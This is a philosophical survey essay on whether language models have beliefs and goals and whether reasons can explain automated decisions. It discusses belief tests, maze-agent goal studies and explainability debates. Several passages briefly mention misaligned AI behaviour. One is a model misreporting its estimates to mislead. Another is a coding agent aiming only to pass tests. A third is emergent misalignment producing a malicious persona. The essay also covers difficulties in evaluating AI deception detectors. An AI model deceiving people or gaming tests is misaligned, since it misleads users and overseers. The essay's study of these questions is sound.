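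Experiments can identify an agent's goal when the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and keeps the same goal in new environments, and when the experimenter can design those environments at will. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list these conditions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They doubt that language model agents meet them, so they combine tests of behaviour with attempts to read the agents' internal states.

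## Tests of whether language models act on consistent beliefs and goals

If interpretationism is right, experiments can show whether a language model has beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman stated the view in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants: a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and build a test around it. An observer infers the model's beliefs from some of its answers, predicts the others, and counts the errors. The observer doesn't need to settle whether the model is conscious or what its network contains.

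Some statements of the view omit the word "rational". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise Goldstein and Lederman as requiring only that the attributed beliefs and desires predict behaviour. The difference matters for systems like Datteri's laundry robot, which reasons fallaciously. An observer can predict its conclusions from its beliefs only if they know about the fallacy.

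In 2024 it was still doubtful that language models behaved consistently enough to pass on either version. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein allowed that a model might represent the world internally but behave in too disorganised a way to have beliefs or desires.

### Names that nobody had used before

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) based its argument on a couple of striking examples, but began by defending the opposing view. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had described language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. On this view, a model's words have meaning only because people meant something by them first, just as a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did.

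The view can even allow for new sentences. A program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with one picked at random from its data. If it printed "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence would be new and false, but it would make sense because both the name and the structure came from human writing.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", an 18th-century pamphleteer who attacked the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody had used it for him before. On the usual account, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If GPT-4 had such an intention,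 this account covers its invented name too. Anyone who says it had none needs another explanation of how the name came to refer to Robespierre.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models can't have them and that their outputs therefore mean nothing. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes an intermediate position, that the outputs can be true or false even though no chain of communication links the names in them to human uses. The argument from new names should therefore persuade only people who are more confident that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre than that GPT-4 has no intentions.

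The example also yields a prediction that doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. An observer who supposes that the model is using the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre will expect it to say "Arras" when asked where Marion Starlight practised law. If a model kept passing such checks across many names and questions, the supposition would be worth keeping.

### Sixteen ways of asking the same question

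Smolin and Wilder ran similar checks on a much larger scale, with nine language models and three tasks. In the first, the model decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, given facts from a US health survey such as age, body mass index and history of high blood pressure. The second used Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model read a transcript of the game as one player had seen it and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about two versions of a social science survey experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

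Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases for each subject and put every case to the model in 16 differently worded requests. Three requests asked how likely something was, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening. The other twelve also asked for a decision but told the model what to base it on, using one of three framings.

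The framings look different but can call for exactly the same choice. Let p be the model's probability that the patient has the disease.

- One request says to screen the patient if p is at least 33.3%.
- Another says that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. Not screening then has an expected cost of 2p, and screening has an expected cost of 1 − p. Screening is better when 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3.
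- A third offers a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise. Its expected value is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p > 1/3.

Replacing 2 with r makes the cut-off 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder also used r values of 4, 9 and 19, which give cut-offs of 20%, 10% and 5%.

If a language model acts on a degree of belief, a single number should connect all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number z. It lies between 0 and 1, it varies from case to case, and they have to infer it from the answers. They assume that the answers are independent of one another given z, so one answer helps to predict another only through what it reveals about z. For a yes-or-no request, the probability P of a yes is given by

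ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β ln[z / (1 − z)]

Here α reflects how readily that particular request produces a yes, and β, which must be positive, reflects how sharply the answer depends on z. The probabilities the model gives in words scatter around z, which ties z to the ordinary probability scale.

Suppose, for illustration, that the tipping point for a request is a z of 1/3, and that one patient has a z of 0.2 and another a z of 0.5. With β = 1, the model recommends screening the first patient one time in three and the second two times in three. With β = 3, it does so one time in nine and eight times in nine. A model with a high β therefore behaves almost as if it compared its degree of belief with a cut-off, while a model with a low β is hard to predict even for someone who knows z exactly.

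Smolin and Wilder estimated these quantities from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. In the table, concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so random guessing scores 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

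| What Smolin and Wilder measured | Most capable models | Less capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for kinds of request already seen | Concordance 0.8 to 0.95, R² 60% to 90% | Much lower |
| Predictions for a new framing, a new subject or both | Concordance close to 1, R² about 60% to 80% | Clearly worse than for familiar requests |
| Share of predictive success from one stated probability alone | Over 90% for the best models | Clearly smaller |
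| Same cut-off in equivalent framings | Largely | Often not |

The results for new framings and subjects bear most directly on the rationality assumption. To predict a model's bets using only data on thresholds and costs, Smolin and Wilder assumed that each bet's tipping point was roughly where its payoffs put it. They also fitted the formula to two subjects and predicted decisions in the third. For strong models the predictions stayed accurate, although they explained less of the variation when Werewolf was the new subject and z came from the likelihood answers alone. An observer who assumes that a strong model will weigh the stated costs sensibly can therefore predict its decisions without having seen it handle that kind of request before.

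To predict weaker models, the observer also has to learn their habits. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another framing, though Smolin and Wilder point out that someone who dislikes risk might do the same. The models' choices still tended to follow z, and Smolin and Wilder think it can be useful to attribute degrees of belief to them, though not ones held as exact probabilities. That fits Cherniak's minimal condition better than a definition that requires rationality, because beliefs predict these models well only when the observer also knows how the models go wrong.

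### Is one number enough for a belief?

Smolin and Wilder also tried using two numbers for each case and replacing their formula with more flexible curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. So for decisions like these, the strong models behave as if they had a single degree of belief about each case.

A much simpler program could also answer all sixteen requests consistently. A kidney disease classifier could add up weighted facts to get a probability, then compare it with each cut-off. Its z would be no more of a belief than the parole tool's score. But the classifier could not play Werewolf or consider a bet described in words. Dennett kept adding abilities of this kind to his thermostat, so the success across subjects is better evidence of belief than a high score in any one.

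Even so, the sixteen requests test a belief narrowly, because they all concern the same yes-or-no question and each ends after one answer. Someone who believes that Jamie is a werewolf will also distrust Jamie's accusations and perhaps warn the other players. Smolin and Wilder leave tests of such behavior in longer tasks to future work.

Every request about a patient also included the same facts, which complicates the interpretation. If two doctors who have never met both consider elderly patients with high blood pressure to be at risk, one doctor's estimates will predict the other's decisions. An interpretationist can say that the two doctors have the same opinions. But anyone hoping that z reveals something particular to one language model would want to know how well another model's answers predict the first model's decisions. If they predicted those decisions just as well, z would reflect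 the facts about the patient as much as anything about the model.

The method also assumes the model is sincere. Suppose a model always reported the opposite of its real estimate and then made every decision as if the report were true. Smolin and Wilder's procedure would infer the wrong z for every case and still predict the model's decisions very well. This is the same ambiguity as in Armstrong and Mindermann's heater, which might want the opposite of what it brings about. The ambiguity seems safe to ignore for kidney screening, but less so where a model might gain from misleading people.

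Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief. Block, for example, would want to know how the model produced its answers. But strong models do well by the interpretationist's standard. An observer who credits them with degrees of belief can predict their decisions in new framings and on new subjects, and it is hard to think of an equally short description that would allow this without mentioning beliefs.

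### Testing for goals

In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the goals came from the requests. Finding out whether a model is pursuing a goal is harder, because a model that fails at a task may lack the ability to do it or may not be using that ability.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate a model's abilities from how fully it uses them. They first estimated the relevant abilities in controlled settings, then worked out the best the model could do with them, as Rajcic and Søgaard explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time when asked for that step alone. If it used both abilities fully, it should complete a task that needs both steps about 81% of the time. If it completes the task only half the time, it seems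 not to be using its abilities fully.

According to Arghal and colleagues, the study found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over between tasks. The main weakness of this approach is that the whole task may require an ability that the separate tests missed, such as keeping track of a plan. A shortfall on the whole task would then look like a lack of effort.

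Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, a maze in text form and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a bias towards one direction.

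The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference may be due to chance.

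This agent behaves as if it wants keys a little for their own sake, like Langosco and colleagues' player, which made detours for keys it could not use. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal does not always override this association. Anyone predicting the agent's behavior should allow for occasional detours, whether or not the association counts as a desire.

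Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the maze from the network's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the decoded map. This suggests that many of the agent's errors came from mistaken beliefs about the maze rather than from a weak commitment to the goal. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because several moves can be equally good in an open maze.

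Another way to look for desires is to give a model a choice of tasks. An extract from Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, published by Daily Nous (2025), describes such experiments. Claude preferred more than 90% of tasks with a positive or neutral impact to opting out. It also preferred open-ended "free choice" tasks to many others, and when it could end conversations, it did so in ways that matched the preferences it had stated and shown elsewhere.

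Consistency can mean that a model's choices match its stated preferences. Decision theorists also require choices to fit a single ranking, so that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A model that chose at random between each pair would violate this in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. Comparing each task only with opting out can't detect these circular preferences, since a model might prefer every task to opting out but have no consistent ranking of the tasks.

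Smolin and Wilder's three equivalent framings test a related kind of consistency. If a model's weighting of missed cases changed with the wording, its cut-offs would differ between the framings, and the strongest models largely avoided this. But the instructions specified the weight, so the result shows only that strong models can apply someone else's priorities consistently. It doesn't show whether they have stable priorities of their own.

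### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They object in part to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which scores a goal by how much it improves predictions. They say that in a maze without cheese, nobody could distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. This isn't much of a problem, because the measure scores any goal that the system cannot affect as 0, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may resolve some of their examples.

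A stronger objection is that experiments cannot settle exactly how to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want to eat that piece, eat any cheese, stop being hungry, or keep the cheese from another mouse. Experimenters can distinguish any two of these goals by changing the maze, but there will always be others they have not distinguished. The same is true of people, yet we predict them well enough without an exact description of what they want. In practice, only some of the distinctions matter. For example, a programmer may need to know whether a coding agent wants the program to work or only wants it to pass the tests, and could find out by giving the agent an incorrect test.

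Goals are also harder to measure when several agents respond to one another. If two mice are competing for cheese and one walks away from it, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the amount of calculation needed to account for this grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B avoided the problem by having only one agent.

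Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence about language models, because Arghal and colleagues looked at a network's activity during a task instead of its weights, and could locate the goal square to within about two squares on average.

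They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) similarly worries that Dennett's definition of an intentional system seems to make agency depend largely on the observer. List prefers to ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent.

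Dennett's answer was that the choice of stance is free but its success is an objective fact, and this works fairly well here too. Two laboratories that agree on a list of goals and a set of environments should get about the same score for the same system. They may disagree about which goals to list, but they can argue about that openly. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves do not object to using such measures in suitable settings if people state the assumptions behind them.

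They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. That would show what the agents do there, but predicting what they will do in any other situation still requires some assumption about their goals or habits.

### Pretence and changes of mind

A language model's apparent beliefs can depend heavily on its prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) studied this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* because identifying a false statement as a lie requires knowing what the speaker believed.

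One of Smith and colleagues' examples comes from MASK, a test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and has a security incident to hide. When the president asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and calm face, as a novelist might. MASK would label this answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. When they asked several of Google's models about such prompts, all except Gemma found most groups of them much less plausible than prompts from real users. When told that it could stop role-playing, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly again.

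In another experiment, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was hard to talk out of this, although convincing evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak could succeed. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so Smith and colleagues think the original prompt changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, rather than just giving it an instruction to follow. If so, Gemini was being honest when it called itself Qwen, even though it would have denied being Qwen in another conversation.

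Such changes are compatible with having beliefs. People change their minds when they learn something new, and a language model learns about its situation almost entirely from its prompt. But an actor who announces on stage that the king is dead has not changed his mind. Interpretationists need a way to tell whether a prompt has changed a model's beliefs or only led it to pretend. Smith and colleagues' follow-up request is a reasonable start, since a model should drop a pretended belief, but not a real one, when someone tells it to stop pretending.

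### Which entity has the beliefs?

When Gemini plays a dishonest agent, the agent believes that there has been a security incident, but Gemini probably does not. Anyone attributing beliefs therefore has to decide which thing has those beliefs. The model, meaning the network with its fixed weights, is the most obvious candidate but a problematic one. As Beckmann and Butlin note, the same weights produce very different behaviour in different conversations, and they do not change during a conversation. A particular piece of hardware is also problematic, because a computer in New York may produce one reply and a computer in Texas the next, and each may be handling many other conversations at the same time.

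Beckmann and Butlin argue that the best of the established candidates is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the thread of a conversation, which can continue even if the company switches to a different model. He speaks of the "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" of such an entity.

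The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates, on Beckmann and Butlin's account, because he thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next. They reply that a language model also stores results from its earlier steps and draws on them for each new word or piece of a word. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st piece draws on

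8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate connections to earlier pieces, each carrying 128 numbers. That is a great many connections, but anyone who has the transcript and the weights can recompute all the stored results. The reply to Birch therefore works only if a lasting mind depends on how one step causes the next, and not just on what information passes between them.

An interpretationist can compare some of these candidates by how well they predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder had two language models reason about 30 cases from each subject, five separate times per case, without asking for a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and subject. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning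 still helped to predict decisions that followed another, but answers and decisions usually matched better when they followed the same reasoning.

Some beliefs are therefore best attributed to the model and others to a single conversation. A model may treat kidney disease as more common in old age whenever the subject comes up, but suspect Jamie of being a werewolf in only one of its conversations about the game.

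Personas, the characters that a model adopts, provide two more candidates: a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. Developers train models to act as a particular helpful assistant by default, but prompts or further training can change this. In emergent misalignment, for example, further training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model act like a malicious character in unrelated conversations too. An observer who recognised the character could predict the model's behaviour on subjects other than code. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take both candidates seriously, though they accept that there may be no single correct answer.

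An explanation of why an agent deleted a file should usually start with the conversation where it happened, because the agent got its information about the file there. If the agent also deletes files in many unrelated conversations, the cause is probably something those conversations share, such as a persona or the model's training.

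## The argument that reasons suffice to explain an automated decision

A prisoner who is denied parole because of a high risk score will usually want to know whether the decision was justified. If a parole officer had judged the risk, the prisoner would probably get a few sentences of reasons. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that the same kind of reasons should normally be enough when a machine makes the judgment. They describe these reasons in Dennett's terms, as explanations from the intentional stance. Zerilli later developed the argument on his own. If the argument is right, people can assess an opaque tool's decisions without tracing its computation.

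### Machines in human jobs

The 2019 argument compares machines with the people they replace. It has four premises:

1. A machine that takes over a person's job should meet the standard of explanation that applied to the person, unless some relevant difference calls for another.
2. Human decision-makers are opaque too, because the reasons they give do not reveal the mental processes behind their decisions.
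3. People accept such reasons anyway, even from judges and officials.
4. Machines can supply reasons of the same kind.

It follows that people should normally accept reasons from machines as well.

The evidence that human decisions are opaque comes mostly from psychology and law. Loan officers form an impression of an applicant in the first few seconds, and tidy clothes improve it. Judges try to ignore prejudicial news coverage, but it seems to affect them about as much as it affects jurors. A judge may also decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

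To show that machines can supply reasons, Zerilli and colleagues point to explanations that researchers have drafted for car insurance. One lists how strongly each factor, such as age or night driving, raised or lowered the predicted chance of an accident. Another tells the driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

In his later paper, Zerilli also uses his scheme for grading systems by how well people can understand them. Every computer program is tractable, because someone could in principle carry out its calculations. A long list of rules is also intelligible, because an expert can inspect its parts. A small linear model is fathomable as well, because a person can hold it all in mind at once. Deep networks and human brains are neither intelligible nor fathomable, so Zerilli sees little sense in holding them to radically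 different standards.

The comparison with humans doesn't settle how much explanation is enough. Someone troubled that a judge's stated reasons may hide the real ones could ask for more explanation from both judges and machines. Zerilli therefore also argues that reasons often suffice in their own right.

### Short explanations that predict

A belief-desire explanation is short. Zerilli imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. The council could explain the ban with scans of its members' brains from crucial moments before the vote, but it would be easier and more useful to report that most members wanted to protect local recreation areas and thought the ban was necessary to do so.

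Such an explanation also predicts behaviour, and Zerilli uses prediction to check it. People judging a decision need to know that the factors cited actually influenced it. If they did, anyone who knew them could have predicted the decision and can predict what the system will do with new cases. Zerilli asks that these predictions be well above chance and at least as accurate as those based on the reasons people give for their own decisions. He concedes that the accuracy of human reasons may be impossible to measure, which makes this standard hard to apply. The explanation must also be brief, because an exact copy of a network would predict every output without explaining any of them.

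His clearest example is a network that had learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow. Researchers discovered this with LIME, a method that makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf, and there was snow in the picture" is short, lets people predict the network's mistakes, and makes it obvious that the reason is bad. Similarly, a prisoner who learned that a scoring tool had treated Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing as signs of criminality would know enough to challenge the legality of the score.

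These explanations let people assess a decision, but they don't show that it was right. A successful explanation can reveal that a decision was indefensible. Assessing the reasons also requires knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know chess can't judge a move from the reasons for it, however clear they are, and the same goes for sentencing or lending.

It is less clear how short an explanation can be and still predict well. Zerilli says a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid shows that a person's age and number of previous convictions are enough to predict the output of a risk tool that uses 137 facts. But the study compared how accurately the tool and a formula using those two facts predicted reoffending. Two tools that are each right for 65 out of 100 people could disagree on as many as 70 of the 100, so equal accuracy doesn't mean that one predicts the other's output well.

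### Malfunctions, unexplained correlations and simple systems

Zerilli accepts that some purposes require deeper explanations. Engineers who want to repair or improve a system need to know how it works, as does anyone investigating a malfunction. Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, argues that neither intentional nor mechanistic explanation suits every case, and that understanding a system's inner workings helps in many cases where researchers want a scientific explanation.

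Another exception covers correlations that nobody can explain. Some correlations can be traced to a third factor. A medical system may find that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the system "believes asthmatics recover well" might wrongly send them home. In other cases nobody can find a third factor, and it would be rash either to trust the correlation or to dismiss it. Zerilli presents this as a case for deeper explanation of the system, but the missing knowledge is about the world, so even a rich explanation of the system may not help, as he admits.

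His exception for very simple systems is harder to defend. He accepts that they count as rational on Dennett's theory, so a belief-desire explanation should be enough to assess what they do. But he suggests that the less a system's processing resembles decision-making, the deeper the explanation people should expect. He exempts trivial matters, such as a coin toss, where people don't ask for an account of the coin's trajectory. He also says that the belief-desire explanation of a simple system may already be a deep account of how it works.

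That last remark seems right, and it removes most of the exception. In the toy parole score, each earlier conviction adds 0.3 and each year of age subtracts 0.05. These numbers are both the tool's "beliefs" about reoffending and its whole mechanism, so there is no deeper mechanism to explain.

The remaining rule requires fuller explanations of simple tools than of complicated ones, with strange consequences. Suppose again that a list of three rules and a deep network always give the same scores. The parole board would have to give prisoners a full account of the rule list but only a summary of the network, although both affect prisoners in the same way. A vendor could then reduce what its customers have to explain by making its product more complicated. The rule also conflicts with the 2019 paper, in which the standard of explanation depends on how much is at stake and not on who or what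 decides.

A better reason to expect full explanations of simple systems is that they take almost no effort to give. But this is also a reason to prefer simple systems.

### Should machines meet a higher standard?

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reject the premise that machines and people should meet the same standard. Their main example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a false reading to an automatic stability system, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. From the intentional stance, the system falsely believed that the nose was too high and acted sensibly to correct it. But many designs could have produced the same belief, and the intentional stance leaves out the details that distinguish them. The detail that mattered here was the system's heavy reliance on a single sensor.

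Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear uncontrollably, it would be misleading to say he wants to insult people. But nobody understands brains well enough to explain most human decisions this way. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm's design, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think people bear more responsibility for what algorithms do and should explain them more fully.

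Zerilli can reply that his exception for malfunctions covers the crash. One can even describe the design flaw in intentional terms, by saying that the system believed whatever one sensor indicated. But someone has to examine the design to find the flaw, and nobody knows beforehand which systems will fail. The exception is therefore much wider than it looks, because investigators need access to the design of every system that might fail if they are to have deeper explanations when one does.

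Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument challenges the premise that machines can supply reasons. They imagine an image classifier that takes 1,200 pixel values and combines them into features such as

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³

This number might determine whether the classifier reports a dog, but it doesn't correspond to any belief that anyone could put into words. A separate program might produce an approximate translation, but nobody could check it against the feature.

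An interpretationist can answer that beliefs need not match internal features one by one. If "it believes that floppy ears and a wet nose mean a dog" predicts the classifier's labels well, including on new pictures, it is a good explanation whatever formula the classifier uses. If no short list of beliefs predicts the labels, the explanation fails Zerilli's own test. Finding out whether a particular machine can supply reasons would then take experiments on that machine. Günther and Kasirzadeh would explain such classifiers by their design instead, but this faces a similar difficulty, because knowing the number of layers and the training method doesn't explain why the classifier labelled one particular picture a dog.

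*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives more practical grounds for treating machines differently. An algorithm makes identical decisions across thousands of cases, so its decisions form patterns that people can check. Nobody can cross-examine it as they would a human official. Its numerical scores, such as 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, also allow exact tests. Someone can change one fact and run the case again without access to the program's code or weights.

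Zerilli and colleagues already considered the point about scale. They note that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country, and they think decisions with wide effects call for a high standard whoever makes them. That is a fair answer about scale, but it doesn't address testing. Nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one fact changed. If people can test machines this way easily and exactly, it would be odd to forgo such tests because they can't do the same with judges.

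Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this makes it a mistake to ask for more transparency from machines. He argues that people can tolerate one another's opacity because the hidden processes are stable, fairly uniform and safe. Some researchers fear that an AI system might fulfil its instructions in a disastrous way, such as turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do. A more everyday worry is that a machine may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect, whereas human racism is predictable. Hill doesn't regard asking more of machines as a double standard, because he would be equally unwilling to trust a new kind of human whose hidden processes changed as fast and varied as much.

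Hill overstates how safe human judgment is, as wars and persecutions show. But he is right that background knowledge fills in much of what human reasons leave out. When a parole officer cites an applicant's record, listeners assume that the colour of the applicant's shirt made no difference. They can't assume that a network ignored such details. Zerilli's best reply is that an explanation which predicts the network's scores across many new cases provides this assurance. But it does so only for the kinds of case that someone has tested, and Bellot and colleagues proved that a system's past behaviour can reveal little about what it will do in new conditions.

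### People who live up to their reasons

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) challenges the comparison between human and machine opacity. He accepts that people sometimes explain a decision by reasons that played no part in it, but doubts that they do so routinely. He argues that giving a reason also changes how people act afterwards, which makes them more predictable.

One of his examples was first used as evidence for the opposing view. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked for their reasons. Most participants didn't notice, and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. But when they saw the same two faces again, they chose the one they had defended. In a similar experiment, researchers misled participants about their own ratings of policy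 statements. Many adopted the false opinion as their own, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

Peters thinks people who give a reason commit themselves to acting on it. A manager who rejects an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with less, so she tends to apply that reason from then on. A separate program that explains a network's outputs has no such effect on the network. Suppose age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, and the program attributes a high risk score to age when the network used ethnicity. The program will keep making this mistake until a programmer corrects it, while a person who cited age would tend to start relying on age.

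Zerilli wrote that there was no basis for thinking a network's reasons less faithful than human ones, but Peters's argument provides one. Peters also worries that people will trust a program's explanation as they would trust a doctor's, without realising that nothing makes the network's behaviour conform to it. He adds that even a doctor's snap judgments may rest on good reasons that she learned in training and has since forgotten.

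But self-regulation comes too late for the first person affected. If the manager really rejected the applicant because of his accent, her later consistency doesn't make his lack of experience the reason he didn't get the job. Commitment can also preserve a mistake, as it did when participants stuck to a choice they had never made. Peters acknowledges that people don't always act in line with the reasons they give and that, as far as he knows, nobody has tested whether human or machine explanations predict decisions better. A network with fixed weights has a different advantage, because an accurate explanation of it stays accurate.

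A language model that explains its own decisions falls between Peters's two cases. The model produces its next steps from text that includes its explanation, so the explanation can influence them. But this influence ends with the conversation unless stored notes or further training carry it over.

### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and explaining them afterwards. She points out that if a simple model reproduced an opaque one perfectly, people could use the simple one instead. Post hoc explanations must therefore be wrong some of the time. An explanation that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

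The errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation gives the wrong result for 100 of 1,000 applicants, and that all 100 are among the 120 applicants under 21. It is then right for only 20 of those 120, or 17%, even though it is right for 90% of all applicants.

Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while citing the wrong factors. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica reporters fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that it depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear and may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the records, so it could have helped the reporters' model match the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

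Zerilli concedes that citing race would be somewhat misleading in such a case. But he thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect a real correlation between race and the factors the tool uses. In his view, an explanation can be idealised without being misleading.

The difference between race and its correlates matters to a prisoner contesting a score. Changing the race entry in the file could change the score if the tool uses race, but not if it uses only age and convictions. In that case, the prisoner would do better to check the list of convictions for errors. Zerilli's standard requires an explanation to predict the outputs for new inputs, and a file in which only race has changed is a new input. The explanation that cites race would therefore fail the standard, strictly applied. Predictive and faithful explanations would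 also differ much less under the strict standard, because an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of every change in the inputs has identified the inputs that affect the score.

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can understand directly. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as criminal records, she finds that simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes forecasts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries at random, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is

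1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

People can also see what a simple model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects many of them don't know this.

This removes much of the reason to use an opaque system for parole, Zerilli's main example, but it doesn't refute his claim about what an explanation of an opaque system needs. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make some of those networks more interpretable without losing accuracy. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do the work of a language model agent, so for such systems the choice is usually between an imperfect explanation and none.

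### What a responsible overseer needs

Often a machine only makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ask what that person needs to know to be morally responsible for the decision. In their example, a manager called Herbert thinks that April, a Black applicant, is among the best three candidates for a job. The hiring system leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation.

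The system may be biased against April, or its recommendation may reflect something that Herbert missed, such as that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whatever he does. He might compare the system's past record with his own, but the records may be equally good, and success in hiring is hard to measure. If he follows a biased recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is. An unexplained recommendation is safe to follow when Herbert already agrees with it, but then it adds little.

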